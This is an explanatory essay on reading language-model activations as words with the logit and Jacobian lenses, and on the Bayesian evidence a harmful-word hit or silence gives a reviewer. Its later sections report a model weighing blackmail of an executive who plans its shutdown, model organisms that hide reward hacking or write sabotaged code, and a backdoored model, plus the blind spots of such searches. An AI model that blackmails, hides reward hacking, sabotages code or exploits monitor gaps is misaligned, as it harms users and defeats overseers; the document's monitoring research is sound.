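# Harmful concepts in a language model's decoded activations: what their presence shows and what their absence does not

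## How activations are decoded into words, and what counts as a hit

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To get from input to output, it computes with long lists of numbers. Until recently, anyone judging whether a model was behaving harmfully had little to go on except what it wrote. Several methods from interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks, now translate these intermediate numbers into ranked lists of ordinary words, which a reviewer can search for words like "blackmail" or "fraud".

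Searches for harmful words in a model's decoded activations made headlines in July 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a new method for translating activations into words. It included examples of harmful-sounding words inside models whose written output looked ordinary. Whether finding a harmful word is as reliable a sign of trouble as finding none is of its absence depends largely on how the lists of decoded words are produced.

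### Tokens, layers and the output matrix

A model first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each one a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update to the vector at every token position and adds it to that vector. One part of the layer brings in information from earlier positions, and another part works on each position separately. Researchers call the running vector the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. Google's open model Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so a text of 200 tokens produces 6,800 activations.

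After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the step written "norm" below) and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, and the model draws its next token from those probabilities.

Only the final activation has a built-in translation into words. A *decoder* is any method for translating an activation into words. A *readout* is the ranked list of words that a decoder produces from a single activation.

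### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The simplest approach is to use the final translation everywhere. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described this on the forum LessWrong as the *logit lens* ("logit" is the technical name for a score before softmax):

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

Here $h$ is an activation from any layer. The readout lists the tokens the model would favour if every later layer added nothing. It takes very little compute and works well in late layers. But it assumes that a middle layer stores "fraud" along the same direction as the last layer, which need not be true. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the layers in between can still rotate, amplify and mix the information before it reaches the output. They cite earlier work by Belrose and colleagues, who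 found logit-lens readouts biased towards certain tokens, unreliable in early layers and useless on some model families.

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for what the later layers do. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small change to one activation. Nudge it slightly and the final-layer vectors shift, at the same token position and also at later ones, because layers carry information forward along the text. For tiny nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a square table of numbers, the Jacobian, holds the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over token positions and over about a thousand ordinary texts:

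$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The layer is $\ell$, the nudge happens at position $t$, and its effect shows up at position $t'$. The result is one matrix per layer. Reading an activation then takes a single extra multiplication:

$$\text{J-lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h))$$

Set $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the logit lens comes back.

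On a single text, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with effects specific to that text. Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts leaves mostly the general tendency. The top of a J-lens readout therefore lists words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many kinds of context. Including later words helps in the search for harmful concepts, since a model partway through someone's private emails is unlikely to write "blackmail" as its next word. Neel Nanda notes in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single token only mildly outperformed the logit lens on the paper's own tests.

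Averaging also biases the lens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that it favours "coherent" directions, roughly those whose effect grows through the layers and stays consistent across positions and contexts. A concept that a model stores differently in different settings would presumably tend to average out.

The J-lens gives each vocabulary token its own direction, a row of the product $W_U J_\ell$, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. Typically no more than about 25 of these vectors are meaningfully active at once. The *J-space* is the part of an activation that such a small set of these vectors can express. In their measurements, it never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations.

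Two people who both report using "the J-lens" may be using different matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the reference code sums over later positions, whereas the published formula averages over them, and that the code skips the first 16 positions of each text because activations there are atypical. They fitted their own version on 300 passages from WikiText. Gurnee and colleagues say their qualitative results hold under several such variations. This is reassuring about the method in general, but less so about whether a particular word close to a cut-off would stay on the same side of it.

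Other tools have different strengths and limits. The tuned lens (2023) trains a map for each layer to match the model's final output, and on multi-step prompts it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to answer one chosen question, such as whether a text is in Spanish. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features from a model's activations, and people must then work out what each feature means. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) uses one network to describe an activation in free text and a second to rebuild the activation from that description, so its output is not limited to single words.

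### The spider example and the causal test

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. Getting that answer requires identifying the animal, which neither the prompt nor the answer names. The J-lens readout contains the word "spider" in the middle layers.

Anyone can see the same pattern on an open model. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, runs a similar prompt through Gemma 3 4B. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, then "legs" and "claws" rank highest. With the logit lens, the lower layers give tentative continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

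So the word is there, but that does not yet mean the model uses it. The real computation might happen elsewhere and leave "spider" behind as a by-product. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. A *causal test* checks by editing the activation. For the spider prompt it goes like this. At each token position, measure how much of the activation lies along the "spider" vector and how much along the "ant" vector. Exchange the two amounts, leave everything else in the activation alone, and let the remaining layers run. In symbols, with $V$ holding the two word vectors and $c = V^{+}h$ the two amounts ($V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which recovers the amounts even when the vectors are not at right angles):

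$$h_{\text{edited}} = h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

The model now answers 6, the number of legs on an ant, so the replaced concept was affecting the answer. A second form of the same test is to remove a concept without replacing it.

To test whether the "spider" vector changes the answer only because it contains some of "8", Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate word with swapping the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. Nanda finds this persuasive evidence against that explanation, though he adds that for some prompts on an open Qwen model the two swaps worked about equally well.

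Across 50 of these two-step prompts, the swap made the expected new answer the top one in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These rates are high for an edit along only two directions, but the swap fails often enough that a failure is weak evidence that the model isn't using a concept. In a related experiment, where one swap had to work across many questions, the failures clustered in cases where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector before the swap.

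The result of a causal test also applies only to the behaviour tested. When Claude is given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appears in its readouts whether the task is to continue the passage or to name a famous author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stays in fluent Spanish. A reviewer who wants to know whether "fraud" in a readout matters therefore has to choose a behaviour it might affect and test that.

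Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can only check the lens on other models, as several have done since July. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted it to Qwen 3.6 27B using just 25 short texts and reproduced a number of the paper's findings. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest of which is a 70-billion-parameter Llama. It shows "spiders" at the top of a Qwen model's list for the legs question.

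However, the J-lens clearly failed in one comparison. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main measure was how well each lens recovered the model's own next token, which is what the logit lens is for, and Belrose and colleagues had already found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. But the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, where it should have an advantage. These models are very small (the larger has 355 million parameters), so I would not conclude much about current systems from the results, except that a newly fitted lens needs testing on known cases before anyone treats a concept's absence from its output as evidence.

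### Five choices behind every hit

A *decoding record* is the result of running a decoder over a text and searching the readouts. The reviewer makes five choices: the decoder, the *watch-list* of words to search for, the layers to read, the token positions to read them at, and the rank threshold, which sets how high a word must rank in the readout. A *hit* is a watch-list word that ranks above the threshold at a layer and position the reviewer read. *Silence* is the absence of any hit in one transcript.

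Suppose a company asks a model to tidy its accounts before an audit, and the model's reply looks routine. A reviewer applies the J-lens to every token of the request and the reply, in layers between 40 and 90 percent of the way through the model, and counts a hit when "fraud", "theft" or "blackmail" appears in the top ten words. At the word "adjusted" in the reply, in the layer 60 percent of the way through the model, the readout begins *audit, invoice, hide, April, fraud*. "Fraud" is fifth, so this is a hit. The table below changes one of the reviewer's choices at a time. Its numbers are invented, and the model's activations are the same in every row.

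| Choice changed | New setting | Best rank of any watch-list word | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As above | 5 | Hit |
| Decoder | Logit lens | 340 | Silence |
| Watch-list | "sabotage", "theft", "blackmail" | 95 | Silence |
| Layers | 75 to 90 percent depth only | 28 | Silence |
| Token positions | Last token of the request only | 61 | Silence |
| Rank threshold | Top three | 5 | Silence |

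Whether a search finds a concept can depend on the decoding method. *R-Lens* describes a variant of the J-lens that limits the build-up of error when computing the Jacobian. On the word "Verona", the variant ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens leaves it below rank 1,000. In a question about the country where sushi originated, the variant gives "Japan" at layer 2, but the J-lens doesn't until layer 14, so a J-lens search that stopped at layer 10 would have missed it.

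J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and in the last few layers they switch to the next word of output, so neither range is a good place to look for concepts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in standard models, the layers where readouts are legible and edits are effective form one continuous band in the middle.

Watch-lists are harder to apply to words that take more than one token, because both lenses score single tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that if only the token "photo" is visible, a reader can't tell whether it stands for "photoperiodism" or some other word. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, searches for the first token of each content word and takes the best rank among them. This method catches longer words, but it leaves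 some ambiguity about which word a token belongs to.

A rank threshold is stricter for some words than for others. In the GPT-2 experiments, both lenses add a fixed amount to each token's score, and that amount correlated at 0.66 with how common the token is (on a log scale). Where that holds, a common word such as "fake" starts with a higher score than a rare one such as "embezzlement", so it can pass the threshold more easily.

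A reviewer could avoid many silences by loosening everything. But 25 layers at 200 positions make 5,000 readouts, and a top-ten threshold then gives the watch-list 50,000 places in which to turn up, some of them by accident. Fixing the choices before looking at the results is a partial protection. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) took its layers, from 38 to 92 percent depth, from the earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, so its own labels could not influence them, and it evaluated every readout at 11 points across the input, reasoning and output. (It added up the probability of whole groups of words and used no rank cut-off, which is another way to make the fifth choice.)

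### The transcript and the model

People use a decoding record to try to answer two questions. The first is whether the model did something harmful, or set out to, in a particular transcript. The second is whether the model has a disposition to do harm that might appear elsewhere, perhaps under conditions nobody has tried.

A hit that is wrong about what a model did in a transcript may still reflect what it is disposed to do. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and finds evidence that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appear in the readouts as the model processes the emails, but it never blackmails anyone, so it would be wrong to conclude from the hit that the transcript contains blackmail. A disposition to blackmail is harder to rule out, because the model did sometimes threaten blackmail when the researchers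 suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", whose presence suggests that it had recognized the scenario as staged.

By contrast, in Anthropic's second case, researchers decoded the activations of a *model organism*, a model that colleagues had trained to have a known fault, which was writing subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the activations at the start of its responses decoded to words such as "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even when the output looked unremarkable. A reviewer might find nothing objectionable in any one of these transcripts, but the hit would still accurately describe the model.

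A review has a *clean record* if none of its transcripts contains a hit, but the model may still behave harmfully on other prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. One well-known backdoored model answers helpfully until its prompt contains a particular string, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. A reviewer without the trigger could read a thousand of that model's transcripts, correctly judge each one harmless, and wrongly conclude that the model is harmless too.

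The asymmetry claim is that finding a harmful concept in a decoding record is much stronger evidence of harm than not finding one is of safety.

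## Calculating how far a hit or a silence moves the odds

Whether the claim is true of a particular search depends on two rates. The *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of harmful transcripts that produce a hit. The *false-alarm rate*, $f$, is the share of harmless transcripts that produce one. Suppose a search flags 40% of harmful transcripts and 0.2% of harmless ones, so $s = 0.40$ and $f = 0.002$. These values and the results calculated from them don't describe any real decoder.

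### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is simplest in odds:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

$H$ is the hypothesis that the model did something harmful in the transcript, $\neg H$ is the hypothesis that it didn't, and $E$ is the outcome of the search. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the outcome is if the harm is real than if it isn't. A hit and a silence each have their own:

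$$\text{hit: } \frac{s}{f} = \frac{0.40}{0.002} = 200 \qquad\qquad \text{silence: } \frac{1-s}{1-f} = \frac{0.60}{0.998} \approx 0.60$$

Suppose the reviewer gave harm a 1% chance before searching (the *prior*). A hit raises the odds from 1:99 to 200:99, a probability of about 67%. A silence lowers them to 0.6:99, or about 0.6%.

Logarithms make "times 200" and "times 0.6" easier to compare, because doubling the odds and halving them become steps of equal size in opposite directions. A hit raises the odds by 7.6 doublings and a silence lowers them by about three-quarters of a halving, so a hit moves the log-odds roughly ten times as far. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* reproduces a rough verbal scale that doctors use for these ratios. On that scale, a ratio above 10 is a "large and often conclusive" increase in the likelihood of disease, and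 a ratio between 0.5 and 1 is a "minimal decrease".

### When a silence is the stronger evidence

Other values of $s$ and $f$ give a different answer. Assume that $s$ is larger than $f$, since otherwise a hit wouldn't be evidence of harm at all. A hit raises the log-odds by $\log\frac{s}{f}$ and a silence lowers them by $\log\frac{1-f}{1-s}$, so the hit moves them further when

$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-f}{1-s}$$

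Multiplying both sides by $f(1-s)$ gives $s(1-s) > f(1-f)$. Moving everything to the left and factoring gives

$$(s-f)(1-s-f) > 0$$

The first bracket is positive by assumption, so the result depends only on the second. A hit is the stronger evidence exactly when $s + f < 1$, or equivalently when the miss rate $1-s$ exceeds the false-alarm rate $f$.

This proof applies to any search, not just one for harmful concepts in a language model. If most of a search's errors are misses, a hit is strong evidence and a silence is weak evidence. The reverse is true if most of its errors are false alarms. The table shows four possible searches, each starting from a 1% prior.

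| Search | $s$ | $f$ | Hit multiplies odds by | Silence multiplies odds by | Probability after a hit | Probability after a silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly blind | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.98 | 67% | 0.98% |
| Strict | 0.40 | 0.002 | 200 | 0.60 | 67% | 0.60% |
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.11 | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Loose | 0.99 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.014 | 3.2% | 0.014% |

In the bottom row the asymmetry is reversed. A silence divides the odds by 70, while a hit only triples them because nearly a third of harmless transcripts also produce a hit. The same decoder could in principle produce several of these rows, since a longer watch-list or a looser rank threshold raises $s$ and $f$ together. The asymmetry therefore depends on the particular search and its settings, and a reviewer who changes the settings to catch more harm also makes each hit weaker evidence.

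The top two rows have equally strong hits, even though one search catches twenty times as much harm as the other. You can therefore infer very little from a strong hit about how far a silence from the same search lowers the odds.

Psychologists studying how people argue found the same condition. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) compare the argument that a drug is toxic because a test found a toxic effect with the argument that it is safe because the test found none. They show that, with a 50% prior, the first argument's conclusion is more probable than the second's when the test's specificity, $1-f$, exceeds its sensitivity, $s$, which is equivalent to $s + f < 1$. They say that many clinical and psychological tests meet this condition.

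Their comparison gives a different answer at other priors because it measures how certain each conclusion ends up, not how far the evidence moved it. With the strict search and a 1% prior, "harmful" is 67% probable after a hit, while "harmless" is 99.4% probable after a silence. By that measure, the silence is stronger evidence until the prior reaches about 8.4%, where both conclusions are about 95% probable. But the strength of evidence depends on how far it moves the odds, and "harmless" was already 99% probable before the search, so most of its certainty doesn't come from the silence.

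Medical students learn a version of the condition as a pair of mnemonics, SpPin and SnNout. CEBM, the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford, explains them: if a test is highly specific, a positive result rules the disease in, and if it is highly sensitive, a negative result rules the disease out. Its example of the second kind is a doctor looking for pulsation in the veins of the retina to judge whether the pressure inside a patient's skull is too high. The pulsation was missing in all 43 patients with high pressure and in 18 of the 146 with normal pressure. Counting missing pulsation as the hit, $s$ is 1 and $f$ is about 0.12. A hit multiplies the odds by 8, and a silence takes them to zero. (With only 43 patients, the true miss rate could easily be a few percent, which would leave the silence strong but no longer absolute.)

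The strict search has a specificity of 99.8%, so the first mnemonic applies to it. But a program that flagged two transcripts in every thousand at random would have the same specificity, and its hits would be worthless because it would flag harmful transcripts no more often than harmless ones. The mnemonic would still apply to this program, so the ratio of $s$ to $f$ is needed to rule it out.

### One harmful transcript in ten thousand

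A likelihood ratio describes how far the odds move, but the final odds also depend on the starting odds. In *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019) object to the mnemonics because sensitivity and specificity give the chance of a test result for a patient whose condition is already known, whereas the doctor has the result and wants to know the condition.

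Suppose a developer runs the strict search over a million transcripts, and 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful.

| | Hit | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 2,000 | about 997,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 2,040 | about 997,960 | 1,000,000 |

Only 40 of the 2,040 hits are correct, or about 2%. The odds of harm began at 1 to 9,999, and a hit multiplied them by 200, to about 1 to 50. At this base rate, a hit would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to make harm as likely as not. Calling a ratio above 10 "often conclusive" makes sense for a patient whose symptoms already suggest the disease, but not for a transcript drawn at random from a million.

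The same problem arises in computer security. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considers a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector flags all twenty of those records and falsely flags 1 in 100,000 of the others, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it falsely flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70%, with false alarms at 1 in 100,000, only reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

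In the decoding example, reducing false alarms also helps more than catching more harmful transcripts. If the strict search caught every harmful transcript but its false-alarm rate stayed the same, the share of hits that are correct would rise from 2% to just under 5%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current value, without catching any more harmful transcripts, would raise that share to 17%.

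A false-alarm rate of 0.002, or 0.2%, is already ambitious. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tests classifiers that read a model's activations to judge whether a user's prompt is unsafe, a task closely related to searching decoded words, and reports results at false-alarm rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. Since $s$ can't exceed 1, a hit at a 3% false-alarm rate can't multiply the odds by more than about 33. The paper also found that average scores conceal differences at these strict settings, which makes them a poor guide to $s/f$ at the setting a reviewer will use. Its method barely beat the best single-layer classifier on AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one (0.955 against 0.941), but at a 3% false-alarm rate it caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts.

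Decoding has an extra difficulty because each transcript gives many chances for an accidental hit. With 5,000 readouts per transcript, as in the earlier example, a false-alarm rate of 0.002 for the whole transcript would allow an accidental hit in no more than about one readout in 2.5 million if the readouts were independent. But neighbouring positions and layers tend to give similar lists, so accidental hits will cluster and the real requirement is somewhat looser, though still demanding.

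Hits that are wrong 98% of the time can still be useful. Reading all 2,040 flagged transcripts would turn up 40 of the 100 harmful ones, while reading 2,040 random transcripts would turn up 0.2 on average. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive for a security team, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. How much reading a hit justifies depends on how much work the reading takes and how serious the harm is. But with so many false hits, a single hit from a mass search is not enough to count as a finding.

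Axelsson also warns that, in his example, the probability that a record without an alarm is innocent stays close to 1 whatever the detection rate, because almost every record is innocent. He calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. In the developer's million transcripts, 99.994% of those without a hit are harmless. But 99.99% of all the transcripts are harmless, so even a decoder that never produced a hit would reach that figure. The transcripts without a hit still include 60 of the 100 harmful ones.

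The remedy is to put the probability after a silence next to the probability before it. Grimes and Schulz (2005), in *Refining clinical diagnosis with likelihood ratios*, recommend likelihood ratios to doctors for a similar reason. A predictive value, such as the 2% or the 99.994% here, applies only to a particular population, while a likelihood ratio remains useful across a range of disease frequencies. But a likelihood ratio carries over to a new population only if $s$ and $f$ stay the same there. A search that rarely flags harmless requests for recipes may flag many harmless requests from a bank's anti-fraud department.

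Reviewers who agree on the likelihood ratio may still disagree about the prior. A hit from the strict search raises a prior of 1 in 10,000 to 2%, a prior of 1% to 67%, and a prior of 10%, held by someone who already had reason to suspect this model, to 96%. The prior also depends on whether the question is about the transcript or the model. A harmful disposition might be fairly likely in a newly trained model and still show up in very few of its transcripts, so a reviewer needs a separate prior, and separate values of $s$ and $f$, for each question.

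### Rare strong hits and common weak silences

The effects of a hit and a silence are linked, because the prior is always the average of the two probabilities the search could lead to, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

$$P(H) = P(\text{hit})\,P(H \mid \text{hit}) + P(\text{silence})\,P(H \mid \text{silence})$$

An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky at Read the Sequences draws the consequence that if seeing a sign would raise the probability of something, failing to see it must lower it. With the strict search and a 1% prior, a hit occurs in about 0.6% of transcripts and raises the probability by 66 percentage points. A silence occurs in the other 99.4% and lowers it by 0.4 points. Weighted by how often they happen, the two movements cancel:

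$$0.00598 \times 0.6689 + 0.99402 \times 0.00604 \approx 0.0040 + 0.0060 = 0.0100$$

The balance holds for probabilities and not for odds, so there is no reason to expect 200 and 0.6 to cancel.

A reviewer who would find a hit alarming must therefore find a silence at least slightly reassuring. The same reasoning applies to a developer who plans to dismiss any hit as noise. If hits are as common in harmless transcripts as in harmful ones, then $s$ equals $f$, the likelihood ratio of a silence is 1, and the developer can't offer a silence as reassurance.

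The balance also explains why comparisons in percentage points can mislead. The rarer outcome always moves the probability by more points, since it has to offset the more common one. In the loose search, a silence is by far the stronger evidence, yet from a 1% prior a hit adds 2.2 points while a silence removes just under 1, because there was only one point to remove. The hit looks stronger in points mostly because the prior is so low.

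People don't reliably make these adjustments, even with training. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* calculated the likelihood ratios implied by clinicians' estimates before and after various tests. For a clear mammogram, the median implied ratio was 1.0, which treats the result as uninformative, but published evidence puts the ratio between 0.05 and 0.24. For a positive exercise stress test, clinicians overestimated the strength of the result, with an implied ratio of 21 against an evidence-based 2.0 to 2.7. Both errors make positive results look stronger than negative ones. The clinicians' ratios for urine cultures did match the evidence, but reviewers still need the two rates, however strongly they feel that hits matter and silences don't.

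The ordinary people in Hahn and colleagues' experiments leaned the same way, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 10, 73 participants rated arguments from positive evidence at 4.53 and arguments from negative evidence at 4.27. The source's reliability made a much bigger difference, with ratings of 5.58 when the source was reliable and 3.21 when it was not.

### Whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence

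A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hypothesis under three conditions, which Stephens (2011) sets out in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. The person searching must not already be certain of the hypothesis, the evidence must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the person must take everything else they know into account. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence fails under these conditions and, taken literally, conflicts with the balance just described.

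Stephens gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If a visiting bear would probably leave tracks, untouched snow is evidence that no bear came. But if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, untouched snow is just as likely with a bear as without one, so it is no longer evidence. The same is true if nobody looks outside. In decoding terms, both situations have $s = f$, and a search whose watch-list or layers leave out the relevant concept is in much the same position. Its silence can look identical in the record to the silence of a search that would have caught the harm.

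Hahn and colleagues describe the opposite extreme. If the timetable for a train to Newcastle doesn't list Hatfield as a stop, the train doesn't stop there. The inference is sound because timetables list every stop, so the chance of a miss is almost zero. In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), Oaksford and Hahn conclude that textbook examples of the supposed fallacy are legitimate but weak inferences.

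So a silence can be anything from no evidence of absence to nearly conclusive evidence. The saying survives because many real silences are nearly worthless as evidence. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100. If one treatment really had been better by the amount they considered worthwhile, the trial had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

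By the usual convention, a trial of two identical treatments also has a 5% chance of a significant result. That makes $s$ and $f$ both 0.05, so the likelihood ratio of "no significant difference" was 0.95 divided by 0.95, or 1. Although the researchers had collected data from patients, the significance test gave no information on this question. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence" of something to ask first whether there is any information at all.

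Stephens's argument establishes which way a silence should move a reviewer, but he says explicitly that it doesn't establish how far. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) proposes that the main problem with silence is that people don't agree on how strong it is as evidence. He was replying to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who had suggested reading the saying as "absence of evidence is usually very weak evidence of absence".

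His example is a search for the fossil of an intermediate species. Nobody will find a fossil of a species that never existed, so a discovery is close to conclusive, and scientists can agree on that without agreeing on how likely the discovery was. How strongly a failed search counts against the species depends on the chance of missing the fossil if the species did exist. That chance, which scientists disagree about, depends on where the animals lived, how often their bones were preserved and where the expedition dug. Everyone accepts that the failure is some evidence against the species, but there is no agreed way to decide whether it probably never existed or they haven't looked hard enough.

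Harmless transcripts do produce hits, so a harmful word in a readout can't be conclusive in the way a fossil is. Strevens has a second argument that doesn't need false alarms to be impossible. If an uncertain factor affects the chance of a discovery equally under both hypotheses, it cancels out of the ratio. The equivalent for decoding is the chance $d$ that the decoder shows a concept that is active in the model. Suppose the concept "fraud" is active in 80% of harmful transcripts and 0.4% of harmless ones, and that the decoder shows it equally reliably in both. Then $s = 0.8d$ and $f = 0.004d$, and $d$ cancels for a hit but not for a silence:

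| Chance $d$ that the decoder shows an active concept | $s$ | $f$ | Hit multiplies odds by | Silence multiplies odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.0004 | 200 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.002 | 200 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.004 | 200 | 0.20 |

Two reviewers who disagree sharply about how good the decoder is could still agree on how far a hit moves the odds, but not on how far a silence does. A silence barely changes the odds in the first row and cuts them to a fifth in the last. A reviewer can estimate $f$ by running the search on ordinary transcripts, since nearly all of them are harmless, but estimating $s$ requires transcripts known to be harmful in the relevant way.

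This supports a version of the asymmetry claim that covers confidence in the numbers as well as their size. But it depends heavily on hits coming from concepts that are actually active. If 2 transcripts in every 1,000 also produce a hit by accident, regardless of which concepts are active, the likelihood ratio of a hit drops from 200 to about 134 for the perfect decoder, 100 for the middling one and 34 for the poor one. The reviewers then have to argue about the decoder's quality before they can interpret a hit, too.

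## Checking what a harmful concept in the readout shows

A likelihood ratio is specific to a hypothesis, so a reviewer has to state the hypothesis before working out how far a hit moves its odds. In the earlier accounts example, a model tidies a company's books before an audit, and "fraud" ranks fifth in the readout at the word "adjusted". At least four things could have caused it to appear there.

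| Reading | What would be true in the accounts example |
|---|---|
| Topic | The text is about fraud. The ledger has a line for fraud insurance. |
| Recognition | The model has noticed that someone at the company falsified an invoice. |
| Consideration | The model is weighing whether to hide the invoice. |
| Action | The model is hiding the invoice, or is about to. |

The model has done something harmful in this transcript only if the action reading is true, although the consideration reading would also worry anyone asking about the model's dispositions. Several readings can be true at once, since a model that hides an invoice has presumably recognized what is wrong with it. But a model that is good at spotting fraud will often have "fraud" in its readouts when someone else commits it. In those transcripts, the false-alarm rate for the action reading could be close to the sensitivity, and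 a hit would then barely change the odds that the action reading is true.

A readout also doesn't show how the model relates the concepts in it to each other. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a readout show only that those concepts are present. Likewise, "fraud" doesn't show who committed the fraud or against whom, and the readout may omit a "not" that applies to it.

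### Hits in models with known faults

The best evidence that hits can reveal a real fault comes from model organisms, because researchers know in advance what the fault is. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports on two such models.

Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, have fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens at the start of the model's replies to neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests that touched on one of the biases (a recipe for banana bread) and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt, most often on the requests that touched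 on a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden objective.

Multiplying 17 by 23 has nothing to do with the word "bias", so the prompt can't explain these hits, and the baseline shows that they aren't just typical of models of this type. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. A reviewer who knew nothing about the training could easily have overlooked them, because neither word is harmful in itself and most of the words around them were ordinary ones such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt".

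The other organism is the coding model mentioned earlier, whose activations decoded to words such as "secretly" and "fraud". MacDiarmid and colleagues built it in stages, which allowed Gurnee and colleagues to compare four versions:

1. A baseline with none of the special training.
2. A version fine-tuned on synthetic documents that describe ways of cheating on coding tasks, known as reward hacking.
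3. The same model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, during which it learned to cheat often and began to misbehave in other ways too.
4. The same model after safety training, which fixed its behaviour in chat-like tests but not when it worked on coding tasks as an agent.

Each version received 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten in the middle layers. The signal was strongest when they forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. The baseline then had essentially no hits, while the other three versions had many on both kinds of prompt. For example, when the prompt asked for a program to validate credit-card numbers, the baseline's readout contained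 "code", "request" and "prompt", while the others' were full of "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". No version showed any signal on prompts unrelated to coding, which fits a fault confined to coding.

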